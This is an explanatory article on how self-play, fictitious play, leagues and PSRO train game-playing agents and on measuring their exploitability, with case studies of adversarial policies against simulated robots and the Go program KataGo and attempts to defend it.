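# Population diversity in self-play and league training as a guard against exploitable strategies

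## Self-play, cycles and exploitable strategies

Self-play trains an artificial agent for a competitive game by having it play against its current self. It needs no human opponents, and the opposition improves at the same pace as the learner. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of a StarCraft II agent of that name, traces the idea from TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM researchers developed in 1992, to AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. A well-known weakness of self-play is that an agent trained only against itself can become very strong and still lose to an unusual opponent, as superhuman Go programs have lost to otherwise weak ones. The usual guard is to train the agent against a population of agents, some still learning and some frozen, whose strategies differ from one another. A few ideas from game theory help explain why this might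 work.

### Policies, games and exploitability

Reinforcement learning is machine learning by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time, without being told which action was right. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network that turns its observations into a probability for each possible action.

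In a two-player zero-sum game, one player gains what the other loses. Let a win count +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and let u(A, B) be policy A's average result against policy B, so that u(B, A) = −u(A, B). In a symmetric game, both players have the same options and payoffs. Rock-paper-scissors is symmetric, and so is chess if a coin toss decides who plays White. Neither player has a built-in advantage in a symmetric game, so its value (the average result when both play as well as possible) is 0.

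A best response to an opponent is the policy that scores highest against that opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly random mixtures, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by deviating alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed to earn, on average, at least the value of the game against any opponent.

Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, define it as the value of the game minus the policy's worst-case payoff. In a symmetric game this comes to

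exploitability(A) = the maximum of u(B, A) over all policies B,

which is simply what a best-responding opponent wins from A. The scale runs from 0 to 1. At 0.2 such an opponent wins 60% of the games if none are drawn, and at 1 it wins every game.

Exploitability differs from strength in the everyday sense. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that a strong chess program with a single losing line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats either of them every time. Ordinary match results can also hide how exploitable an agent is. Timbers and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning method to train an agent for Leduc poker, a miniature poker with six cards, and then matched it against a near-equilibrium strategy. The agent lost by 0.72 points a game, but a best response would have taken about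 2.39 points a game from it, slightly more than the 2.37 it would take from a player acting at random. Computing a best response exactly requires going through the whole game tree, and Go has roughly 10^170 decision points, so exploitability in large games has to be estimated.

### The rock-paper-scissors cycle

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. Its payoff matrix, the table of average results of every strategy against every other, shows the row player's result:

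| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Suppose an agent that always plays rock trains against itself until it finds the best response, which is paper. The paper player then trains against itself and arrives at scissors, and the scissors player arrives at rock. Each version wins every game against the one before it, which is the only test self-play applies, but after three rounds the agent is back where it began. DeepMind describes such an agent as "chasing its tail" and attributes the problem to forgetting. The scissors version beats the paper version it has just replaced but loses to the rock version before that.

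Measuring exploitability reveals the lack of progress. Always-rock loses every game to paper, so its exploitability is 1, as it is for always-paper and always-scissors. If a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, an opponent earns s − p on average by playing rock, r − s by playing paper and p − r by playing scissors. The player's exploitability is the largest of these payoffs. A player who chooses rock half the time and the others a quarter each has an exploitability of 1/4, because an opponent earns that much by playing paper. Only the equal mixture, which is the Nash equilibrium, makes all three payoffs 0, and plain self-play between pure strategies never comes near it.

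The safety has a price. The equal mixture breaks even on average against everybody, including a player who foolishly plays rock every time.

### Transitive and cyclic parts of a game

Plain self-play works without cycling in transitive games. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, call a game transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. In such a game, an agent that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones. A non-transitive game contains at least one trio that breaks this rule.

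Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, use a stricter definition that is easier to work with algebraically. A game is transitive if every policy has a rating f and the result of a match is the difference in ratings: u(A, B) = f(A) − f(B). Chess ratings use a similar formula, in which the chance of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference. In such games, self-play has an advantage over practice against a fixed opponent. Once a learner is far ahead of a fixed opponent, it wins nearly every game, so small changes in its play don't affect the result and it has nothing left to learn from. In self-play the opponent is equally strong, so small changes still affect the result and the learner can keep learning from them.

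At the other extreme is the cyclic game, where every policy's wins against some opponents exactly balance its losses to others, so that its average result over all policies is 0. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. The proof is short enough to give in outline. Let f(A) be the average result of A against all policies, and write

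u(A, B) = [f(A) − f(B)] + c(A, B),

where c is whatever the ratings leave unexplained. The first part is transitive by construction. For the second, hold A fixed and average over B. The left side averages to f(A). The bracket averages to f(A) as well, because one policy's win is another's loss and the ratings therefore average to 0. So c averages to 0 for every A, which is the definition of a cyclic game.

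For example, rock-paper-scissors can be extended with a fourth move, a dud that loses to the other three and draws with itself. If each move's rating is its average payoff against all four moves, rock, paper and scissors each get 1/4 and the dud gets −3/4. The ratings fully account for the dud's defeats (1/4 minus −3/4 is 1), and the cycle among the other three moves is left over as the cyclic part. An agent that starts self-play with the dud will first improve by dropping it, then begin to cycle through the other moves. A chart of its ratings would show a rise followed by a plateau, but not the cycling.

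Ratings also depend on which policies are included. If a second copy of scissors replaces the dud, rock's rating is 1/4, scissors' is 0 and paper's is −1/4. Rock now looks like the best move, although the rules haven't changed.

Balduzzi and colleagues think few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic. They expect cycles mostly in games where players move at the same time or cannot see everything, such as poker and StarCraft.

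### Fictitious self-play

One remedy for forgetting is to keep training against old opponents. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of the other's past play. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015) turned this into a machine-learning method, fictitious self-play, in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*. Zhang and colleagues describe the form now common, in which the agent trains against all its past versions, each chosen with equal probability.

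Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the effect. Suppose both players start with rock and settle ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. They play rock once, then paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. After nine rounds the history holds one rock, three papers and five scissors, and a player who mixed the moves in those proportions would have an exploitability of 2/9. After 36 rounds the counts are 8, 12 and 16, and the exploitability is 1/9. Whenever one move is too common in the history, the players next choose the move that beats it, which pulls the average back towards the equal mixture. The average still circles, but the circles shrink, and Cloud and colleagues plot this path as a slow inward spiral.

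Fictitious play converges slowly. Quadrupling the number of rounds only halved the exploitability, and Cloud and colleagues prove that fictitious play with random tie-breaking does no better than this in cyclic games. The general guarantee, proved by Julia Robinson in 1951, is weaker. If the players have m and n strategies, exploitability falls at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where t is the number of rounds. The exponent is −1/4 for rock-paper-scissors. With a hundred strategies on each side it is −1/198, which guarantees almost no reduction in exploitability within any practical training time.

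Only the average strategy converges. The individual best responses keep cycling through rock, paper and scissors, and the latest one is always as exploitable as always playing rock. Getting the safe strategy therefore requires keeping the average. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, did this with two neural networks per agent, one learning a best response to the opponents' past behaviour and the other learning to imitate the agent's own past best responses. In Leduc poker this reduced exploitability to 0.06 on their scale, while a standard deep reinforcement learning method failed to converge. The long memory mattered, because training diverged when the imitating network learned only from a sliding window of recent play.

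It is less clear how much fictitious self-play helps in larger games. Ding's Princeton thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compared it with plain self-play by training a fresh opponent against each finished agent and recording how much that opponent won. In two small, randomly generated games, the opponent won less against fictitious self-play (0.38 and 0.69) than against plain self-play (0.45 and 1.24). Across six two-player video games, fictitious self-play did better in three and worse in three. This is perhaps to be expected, since Robinson's theorem assumes exact best responses and unlimited rounds, which are unavailable to a neural network with a fixed training budget. DeepMind likewise found fictitious self-play insufficient to produce strong StarCraft agents, and extended it into a league of specialised opponents.

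### Convergence and the two uses of diversity

Training has converged when an agent no longer improves against the opponents it trains on, but other opponents may still be able to exploit it. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that trains only against always-rock converges on paper, with a perfect record and an exploitability of 1. If it meets rock and paper equally often, it still converges on paper, which now averages 1/2, while scissors averages 0 and rock −1/2. The payoff matrix for a population of only rock and paper looks transitive, with paper on top, and adding scissors reveals the cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude more generally that an agent that looks inferior within a finite population may always be part of a cycle that the population only partly covers.

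Heinrich and Silver note that a Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of self-play. In principle, if an agent were a best response to itself in a symmetric zero-sum game, no opponent could exploit it. In practice, convergence means only that the learning algorithm has stopped finding improvements, and it may well have missed some. Ding reports that self-play in the Atari game Boxing sometimes produced an agent that hid in a corner of the ring and avoided all contact. This worked reasonably well against average opponents that had never learned to look there, but a freshly trained opponent that discovered how to reach the corner soon learned to beat the agent heavily. Even the best self-play agent conceded a reward of about 99 to a freshly trained opponent, in a symmetric game whose value is 0, and the best fictitious self-play agent conceded 94.

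Diversity is meant to fill in the missing opponents, and researchers apply it in two ways that are easy to run together. Opponent variety is diversity that reaches an agent through the opponents it trains against. The agent's own reward stays what it was, namely winning, and only the games it plays are different. The exploiter agents in DeepMind's league, whose job is to expose the flaws of the agent that matters, provide variety of this kind. A diversity bonus, by contrast, is a term added to an agent's own reward for differing from other agents:

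total reward = game result + λ × difference from the others,

where λ sets how much the difference counts. Zhang and colleagues list several methods that put a term of this sort into the training objective.

Changing an agent's opponents and rewarding it for being different can both move it to the same new strategy, but for different reasons. Suppose a learner plays paper because its only opponent plays rock. If a scissors player becomes the opponent in half the games, paper's average payoff falls from 1 to 0 while rock's rises to 1/2, so the learner switches to rock. Now suppose instead that the opponent still plays only rock, but the learner earns a bonus of λ for playing anything other than paper, which another agent in the population already plays. If λ is above 1, the learner again switches to rock, and now draws every game that it could have won. The loss of task performance that results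 when an agent is also rewarded for something else is called drift. The risk is greater when the measure of diversity ignores performance, because an agent can then score highly by finding new ways to lose. Balduzzi and colleagues observe that diversity measures typically do ignore it, and compare only agents' weights or behaviour.

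## Testing an agent by training an opponent to beat it

Exploitability depends on the best possible opponent, which nobody can compute for a game as large as Go. Instead, researchers usually freeze the agent they want to test, so that it stops learning, and train a new opponent solely to beat it. The opponent's winnings are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, because the best possible opponent would win at least as much.

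### How the test works

A frozen agent always follows the same rule, so a new opponent can treat it as part of the environment, like the shuffle in a card game. Training the opponent is then a one-player problem, which standard reinforcement learning can handle. The trained opponent is called an adversarial policy, or attacker for short. It only has to beat this one agent and may play very badly against any other.

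An attacker's win rate gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and there are no draws, an attacker that wins a share w of its games has an average score of w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1. A 97% win rate therefore means that the agent's exploitability is at least 0.94. A 40% win rate gives a bound of −0.2, which is uninformative because exploitability in a symmetric game can't be below 0.

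Timbers and colleagues call the resulting estimate approximate exploitability, and they checked how tight the bound is in games small enough to solve. Against their trained Leduc poker agent, the learned opponent won 93% of what an exact best response would have won. In a simplified form of two-player Texas hold'em, it won 99% of the possible amount from a player acting at random, but only 69% from a player that always calls. Learning was also much slower than exact calculation in Leduc poker, taking 150 seconds instead of 30 microseconds.

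A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess agent and attacked it at several stages of its training. The attack worked on the version from 50,000 training steps and failed on every version from 100,000 steps onwards. Yet the agent's network, playing without search, could not beat the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level, so it almost certainly had weaknesses. The attacker started from a randomly initialised network, and Timbers and colleagues suspect that it never found a way to win, so its games gave it no signal about how to improve.

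In Go, the same method beat the agent no matter how much search the agent used, although the weakness took longer to find when the agent searched more. The agent ended games while its opponent's dead stones were still on the board. Human players would have removed those stones and given the agent the win, but most computer Go programs count them when scoring. An attacker exploits the game as programmed, so its high win rate doesn't always reveal a weakness that matters.

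### Simulated robots that lose to a fallen opponent

Adversarial policies first drew attention in simulated sports. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained attackers to beat humanoid robots that other researchers had trained for one-on-one contests. Those robots had practised against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, which is close to the fictitious self-play described above. In one contest, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker succeeded in 47% of games, while the attacker succeeded in 86% without ever standing up. It fell over and lay in a contorted position, and the runner lost its balance without being touched. The attacker had trained for 20 million time steps, compared with at least 680 million for the robots it faced.

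The attacker had found particular postures that disrupted this runner. The runner had never seen an opponent on the ground, but that alone does not explain its losses, because a blocker that lay limp and one that moved at random each won less than 1% of games. Gleave and colleagues confirmed this by blinding the runner, replacing what it saw of the opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the attacker, so the weakness came from being able to see the opponent. Blinding also made the runner worse against the normal blocker, which now stopped it in 78% of games.

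The attack worked better against some agents than others. In a sumo contest a fallen robot loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One of the three robots it faced fell over 88% of the time while trying to tackle it. Against the other two, the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than a normal opponent did. Four-legged robots, which have fewer joints for an opponent to observe, were harder to attack than humanoids. Gleave and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent becomes more vulnerable as its opponent controls more of what it observes.

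To fix this, Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the attacker, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A runner that practised only against the attacker could no longer deal with the normal blocker, so they also trained one against both. That runner lost to the normal blocker in 57% of games, up from 48% before the extra training. When they repeated the attack on each runner, new attackers won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying where the runner would trip over them.

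Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, because the new attackers had to make physical contact instead of just confusing the runner. They proposed continually adding new agents to a pool of training opponents to keep it diverse, and later experiments tested this idea.

### The attack on KataGo

The simulated robots were clumsy by human standards, so it was unclear whether a highly skilled agent would have such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. They capture stones by surrounding them, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

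KataGo learns by self-play and chooses each move by combining a neural network with a search through possible next moves and replies. In each step of the search, called a visit, it follows a line of play from the current position to one it has not yet examined, and the network estimates who is winning there. KataGo plays better with more visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits, it is already much stronger than the best human players.

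The attacker started from random weights, played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required being able to run the network on any position but not access to its weights. To avoid the trouble Timbers and colleagues had in chess, Wang and colleagues first trained the attacker against an early, weaker version of KataGo. They moved on to stronger versions, and then to more visits, whenever the attacker was winning often enough.

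The attacker first exploited an almost trivial weakness in how KataGo decides to pass. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass when the computer scoring rules gave the attacker the win. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early and ran the attack again.

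The second attacker found a weakness in KataGo's play itself. It builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround them with a ring, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, a simple move for an amateur, but it misjudges the danger until the attacker captures the whole ring.

This attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% at ten million visits, so KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.44 even with that much search. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacker took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Human experts learned its strategy and beat KataGo unaided. The attacker also won some games against other leading Go programs that it had never trained against.

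With unlimited computation, anyone could beat KataGo by training a better Go program, so Wang and colleagues looked for a cycle as well as a high win rate. They found that their attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. Because KataGo is one of the strongest Go players in the world, this cycle is a reason not to rely on the earlier argument that games such as Go become more transitive as players improve.

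### Three attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo looked like a good candidate for repair because it had more than enough skill and people could describe its main weakness in a sentence. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and judged each by training new attackers against the defended program.

Besides win rates, robustness can be measured by the computation needed to produce a successful attacker. An agent's training-compute robustness at level p is the least computation that produces an attacker able to beat it at least a fraction 1 − p of the time, using no more computation per move than the agent does. Every successful attack puts an upper limit on this number, but nobody can be sure that an attack requiring less computation doesn't exist. At the 50% level, the computation used to train the agent is also an upper limit, since a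 copy of the agent would win half the games.

**Training on hand-made positions.** To defend against the ring attack, KataGo's developer, David Wu, added hand-written positions containing it to the program's main training run in December 2022. KataGo still learned by self-play, but 0.08% of its games started from these positions. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more examples. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker.

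The defended program remained vulnerable to a retrained attacker. Tseng and colleagues continued training the original attacker against the defended program, and the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This took 8% of the computation used for the defence, and the attacker's strategy changed only slightly.

Training from an early attacker that had not yet learned the ring attack also exposed an unrelated weakness. In this "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, a setting at which that version is comfortably superhuman.

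In February 2024 Wu added positions from the gift attacker and a recent ring attacker to KataGo's training. By May the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new ring attacker, which won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. This extra training took 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), less than 1% of the 41,511 that had gone into KataGo by then.

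Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which they first trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. When training KataGo, they used the frozen attacker as the opponent in 18% of games and self-play in the rest, to preserve KataGo's ordinary skill. At 16 or more visits, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier ones.

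Even so, the ninth attacker won 59% of games against the ninth defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues also trained an outside attacker, which began from the same early network as the gift attacker but never played the eight intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, though it was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. More search largely defeated it, and it won only 4% at 4,096 visits.

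The defence therefore made KataGo somewhat more robust, but the version that had gone through nine rounds was weaker than the original, which won 66% of their games when both used 4,096 visits. The attackers took 5,114 GPU-days of computation in total, and the defenders took 282.

The rounds again showed that a failed attack proves little about an agent's safety. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did badly against the defenders of their own rounds, but the ninth beat all nine KataGo defenders at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers had simply got stuck.

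KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its representation of the board from small local patches. Wu had suggested that the network might be learning a local test for whether a group of stones is safe, and that this test fails on large rings because they can stretch across much of the board. Tseng and colleagues replaced the network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and trained the new program from scratch. They estimate that it plays at the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

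A retrained ring attacker won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, which loses to amateurs and had never trained against the transformer, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. This suggests that the two kinds of network share the weakness. Reaching the 78% win rate took a lot of computation. Including the training it inherited from the original attacker, the new attacker had used more than four times as much computation as its target. The additional training alone took about 409 GPU-days, or roughly 73% of the transformer's 563.

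The table compares the main results. Its last column includes the training of any earlier network the attacker started from.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, relative to program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | original ring attack | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
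| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024, hand-made positions | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024, hand-made positions | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | outside attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

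*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more hopeful result for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. The researchers trained two small networks on a million human games and had each play the original ring attacker from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The purely convolutional network lost 70% of the games, and the mixed network lost 24%. But the attacker had never trained against the mixed network. Training KataGo on hand-made positions had also been enough to stop the original attacker, until Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker.

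### Nine variants of one attack

Every attacker in the nine rounds used the ring, and they differed mainly in its size and position and in the stones inside it. The second built a very large group inside the ring, and the ninth built a small, diamond-shaped one. The outside attacker rediscovered the ring attack on its own. Humans find the variants about equally easy to handle, and someone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against them all, but KataGo's defences did not carry over in this way.

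Wu offers an explanation in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an online post about the same experiments. A ring can be large or small, the group inside it can be safe, doomed or undecided, and the surrounding groups can have more or less room to escape. These features combine into an enormous number of different fights. Comparable fights without a ring come up often enough in self-play for KataGo to learn them reasonably well, but rings are rare, and what KataGo learns elsewhere doesn't transfer to them well enough. An attacker doesn't need to explore the full range. Once it finds one fight that KataGo misjudges, it repeats that fight without finding the others.

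If Wu is right, a defender that trains against one attacker at a time is exposed to very few of its weaknesses, and each repair leaves most of them in place. Tseng and colleagues similarly conclude that "diversity in training" is one of two key gaps, the other being defences that generalise efficiently. They suspect the problem is self-play itself, in which an agent meets only one opponent, identical to itself in strength and reasoning. Part of their reason is that the transformer was vulnerable too, which made network architecture a less likely cause. They did not test the idea by training a Go program against a varied population, but they suggest that population methods might find and remove such weaknesses automatically. They also expect that a large enough collection of attacks could fully protect a Go program, if someone finds a much more efficient way to produce them.

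Instead of training an attacker, one could search for situations that an agent handles badly, which might give more variety. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes such a method, MADRID, which requires no training and uses a quality-diversity search to collect many different solutions rather than a single best one. The same work still cites the 97% win rate as its example of a successful attack on KataGo. No published study appears to have trained new attackers against the KataGo networks of 2025 or 2026, so it isn't known how well those networks would resist them.

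### Cheaper tests and misleading ratings

Training a strong attacker can take hundreds or thousands of GPU-days, so researchers often rely on tests that need less compute. One is to play the finished agent against all its frozen past versions and record the worst result, which reveals forgetting that an average would hide. If a rock-paper-scissors agent has been through rock and paper and now plays scissors, its average against its own history is 0, but its worst result is −1. But this test covers only strategies the agent has already met. After nine rounds of adversarial training, KataGo did well against the first eight attackers and still lost to a new one. Comparisons between whole populations, such as relative population performance, have the same limitation because they include only opponents that somebody has already trained.

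Another option is to keep some opponents out of training and use them only for testing. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) compared agents' results against such opponents with an internal ranking and found that different agents did best on the two measures. The agents played Exploding Kittens, a two-player card game with hidden hands and a good deal of luck. Ananda Kumar trained them with five recipes, mostly against pools that combined frozen copies of the learner with fixed opponents such as a rule-based program. The best 20 agents then met in a playoff with 2,000 games per pair.

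Two of the recipes differed only in how they chose opponents. The baseline chose freely from the whole pool, while the variant reserved at least 40% of its draws for the fixed opponents. In the playoff, the variant's three agents came 16th, 17th and 20th, and the baseline's five averaged 14th. But the variant's agents did better against two language models, which played from a text description of the same information. The language models won 7.3% of their games against the variant's agents and 14.8% against the baseline's. Across all 20 agents, playoff rank and success against the language models were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of −0.12).

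Ananda Kumar argues that an agent that mainly plays copies of itself becomes good at beating similar players, which are the ones it meets in an internal playoff. Fixed opponents give it practice against other styles. This explanation fits the result, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because Ananda Kumar ran each training recipe with only one random seed and did not try other values of the 40% setting.

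The same games show that a rating can mislead even within a league. The ratings r follow a chess-style formula for the chance that player i beats player j:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)).

Such ratings cannot represent a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In a round robin of 50 agents, 15% of the trios among the top 20 formed a cycle. The agent with the highest rating ranked eighth by number of opponents beaten. It won 76% of its games against its easiest opponent, which raised its rating, but only 37% against its hardest. The playoff champion had a lower rating but won at least 49% of its games against every opponent.

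Exploitability depends only on the worst matchup, so it reverses that order. An agent that loses 63% of its games to some opponent has an exploitability of at least 2 × 0.63 − 1 = 0.26, while the champion's figure is 0.02. Both are lower bounds because they come only from opponents that happened to be in the tournament.

Ratings that a league computes during training are harder still to interpret. Ananda Kumar calculated each training run's rating against that run's own pool, so ratings from different runs are not comparable, and they did not match the order of the later tournament. The learner also always moved first in training, which probably inflated its win rates. In the round robin, where the agents took turns to start, the first player won 63.4% of games.

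The outside opponents in this study were also a limited test. The variant also did best against a random player and the rule-based program, but both had been in its training pool, so only the language models were new to it. They were weak players and lost nearly nine in ten games to the trained agents. Ananda Kumar did not train an attacker against any of the agents, so even the one that did best against the language models might lose almost every game to an opponent trained to beat it.

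## Building a population from best responses

In KataGo's nine rounds of adversarial training, each attacker learned to beat only the latest defender, and all nine learned variants of the same attack. The policy-space response oracles (PSRO) method also adds one agent at a time, but it trains each new agent against a weighted mixture of all the agents found so far. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced PSRO as a common framework for several older methods, including fictitious play.

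### The PSRO loop

PSRO starts with a single policy, usually one that acts at random, and repeats four steps:

1. Play the agents in the population against each other and record the average results in a payoff matrix.
2. Treat the matrix as a small game in which each player's only move is to choose an agent. Solve this game for a mixture p, which gives agent i the weight p_i.
3. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning, drawing its opponent for each game from the frozen agents with probabilities p.
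4. Add the new agent to the population.

Step 3 is the same one-player problem as training an attacker, except that the target is a mixture. The new agent v should maximize its average result, Σ p_i u(v, w_i), where w_i is the i-th agent in the population. An "oracle" is any procedure that returns such a response. The final product is also a mixture, played by drawing an agent from the population before each game.

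The rule for choosing p largely determines how the method behaves. If p puts all the weight on the newest agent, PSRO cycles through rock, paper and scissors, as self-play does. Weighting all agents equally gives fictitious self-play. The most common choice is a Nash equilibrium of the payoff matrix, but Lanctot and colleagues warn that a response to an equilibrium may generalise badly to situations that equilibrium play never reaches. They therefore give every agent at least a small weight. AlphaStar's league is similar to PSRO but gives agents more specialised roles.

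### Double oracle and its guarantee

PSRO with Nash mixtures and exact best responses is an older algorithm called double oracle. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) presented it for a robot that had to cross a mapped room without being seen by hidden sensors. The robot's strategies are paths, and its adversary's are sensor placements. There are too many paths to list, but a fast route-planning algorithm can find the best path against any given mixture of placements.

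In a finite game, double oracle always reaches a Nash equilibrium. Each round, both players add a best response to the other's current mixture. Because the number of strategies is finite, eventually neither player has a new one to add. At that point neither can do better by switching to any other strategy in the full game, so the two mixtures form an equilibrium. In every round, the two best responses also give upper and lower bounds on the value of the game, so one can stop early and know how large the error could be.

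In the worst case, the algorithm adds every strategy in the game and is slower than solving the game directly. In tests by McMahan and colleagues, it needed only 14 to 47 rounds. On a map with 328 possible sensor placements, double oracle took 8.4 seconds and a standard solver took 104.2 seconds.

The guarantee no longer holds with neural networks, because reinforcement learning only approximates a best response. Failure to find a winning response is therefore only weak evidence that none exists, as with a failed attack on a single agent.

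### Rock-paper-scissors, one agent at a time

Suppose double oracle starts with a population of {rock}. The only possible mixture is all rock, which has an exploitability of 1, and the best response is paper. In the population {rock, paper}, paper beats rock and draws with itself, so the Nash mixture is all paper. Scissors beats paper in every game, so the exploitability is still 1. Once scissors joins, the Nash mixture is a third of each, and the exploitability falls to 0 because no response can win on average.

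Adding paper did not reduce exploitability, but the algorithm would not have found scissors without it. Lanctot and colleagues cite rock-paper-scissors as a worst case for double oracle because its only equilibrium uses every strategy.

Progress can be just as slow in a game with no cycles and a simple equilibrium. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, describe a game in which two players simultaneously name a number. The player with the bigger number wins one point, or two points if it is bigger by exactly one. The highest allowed number beats all the others, so the equilibrium is to name it. But the best response to 0 is 1, which earns two points where any higher number would earn one, the best response to 1 is 2, and so on. If the numbers have 20 binary digits, double oracle starting from 0 needs 1,048,575 additions,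 and an opponent can win two points a game from the population's mixture until the last addition.

Zhang and Sandholm add that PSRO does much better than this in practice, usually producing strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games far too large to enumerate. Still, everyone who runs PSRO on a large game stops it early, and they could be stopping at the equivalent of {rock, paper}.

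### Anytime variants

Exploitability can also rise from one round to the next. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three strategies. The second beats the first by 1, the third beats the second by 2, and the first and third draw. If double oracle starts from the first strategy, its exploitability is 1. It then adds the second strategy and moves all the weight to it, which raises its exploitability to 2.

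The trouble is that the Nash mixture is safe only against opponents already in the population. Anytime double oracle instead chooses the mixture that loses least to any opponent in the full game:

choose p to minimise the maximum of u(B, p) over all policies B.

In the example, this puts 2/3 of the weight on the first strategy and 1/3 on the second, which gives an exploitability of 2/3. Adding an agent can never increase exploitability under this rule, because the old mixture remains available. The two rules compare as follows for rock-paper-scissors.

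| Population | Nash mixture within the population | Its exploitability | Least exploitable mixture | Its exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock | rock | 1 | rock | 1 |
| rock, paper | paper | 1 | 1/3 rock, 2/3 paper | 1/3 |
| rock, paper, scissors | equal | 0 | equal | 0 |

In the middle row, the best responses to 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper are paper and scissors, which both earn 1/3. If the algorithm picks paper, which is already in the population, it gets stuck. The exact version therefore requires a response that is not yet in the population. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard to ensure when reinforcement learning supplies the responses, and suggest a diversity bonus as one way to do so.

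Finding the least exploitable mixture requires information about opponents outside the population. Anytime PSRO, the version for large games, continuously trains one such opponent and adjusts the mixture's weights in response. It loses the strict guarantee that exploitability never rises, but exploitability rarely rose in the experiments. The difference from plain PSRO was clearest in a small game with continuous actions, where plain PSRO became more exploitable than its random starting policy and took about five million games to return to that level. In Leduc poker with neural networks, Anytime PSRO was competitive with PSRO and progressed much more smoothly.

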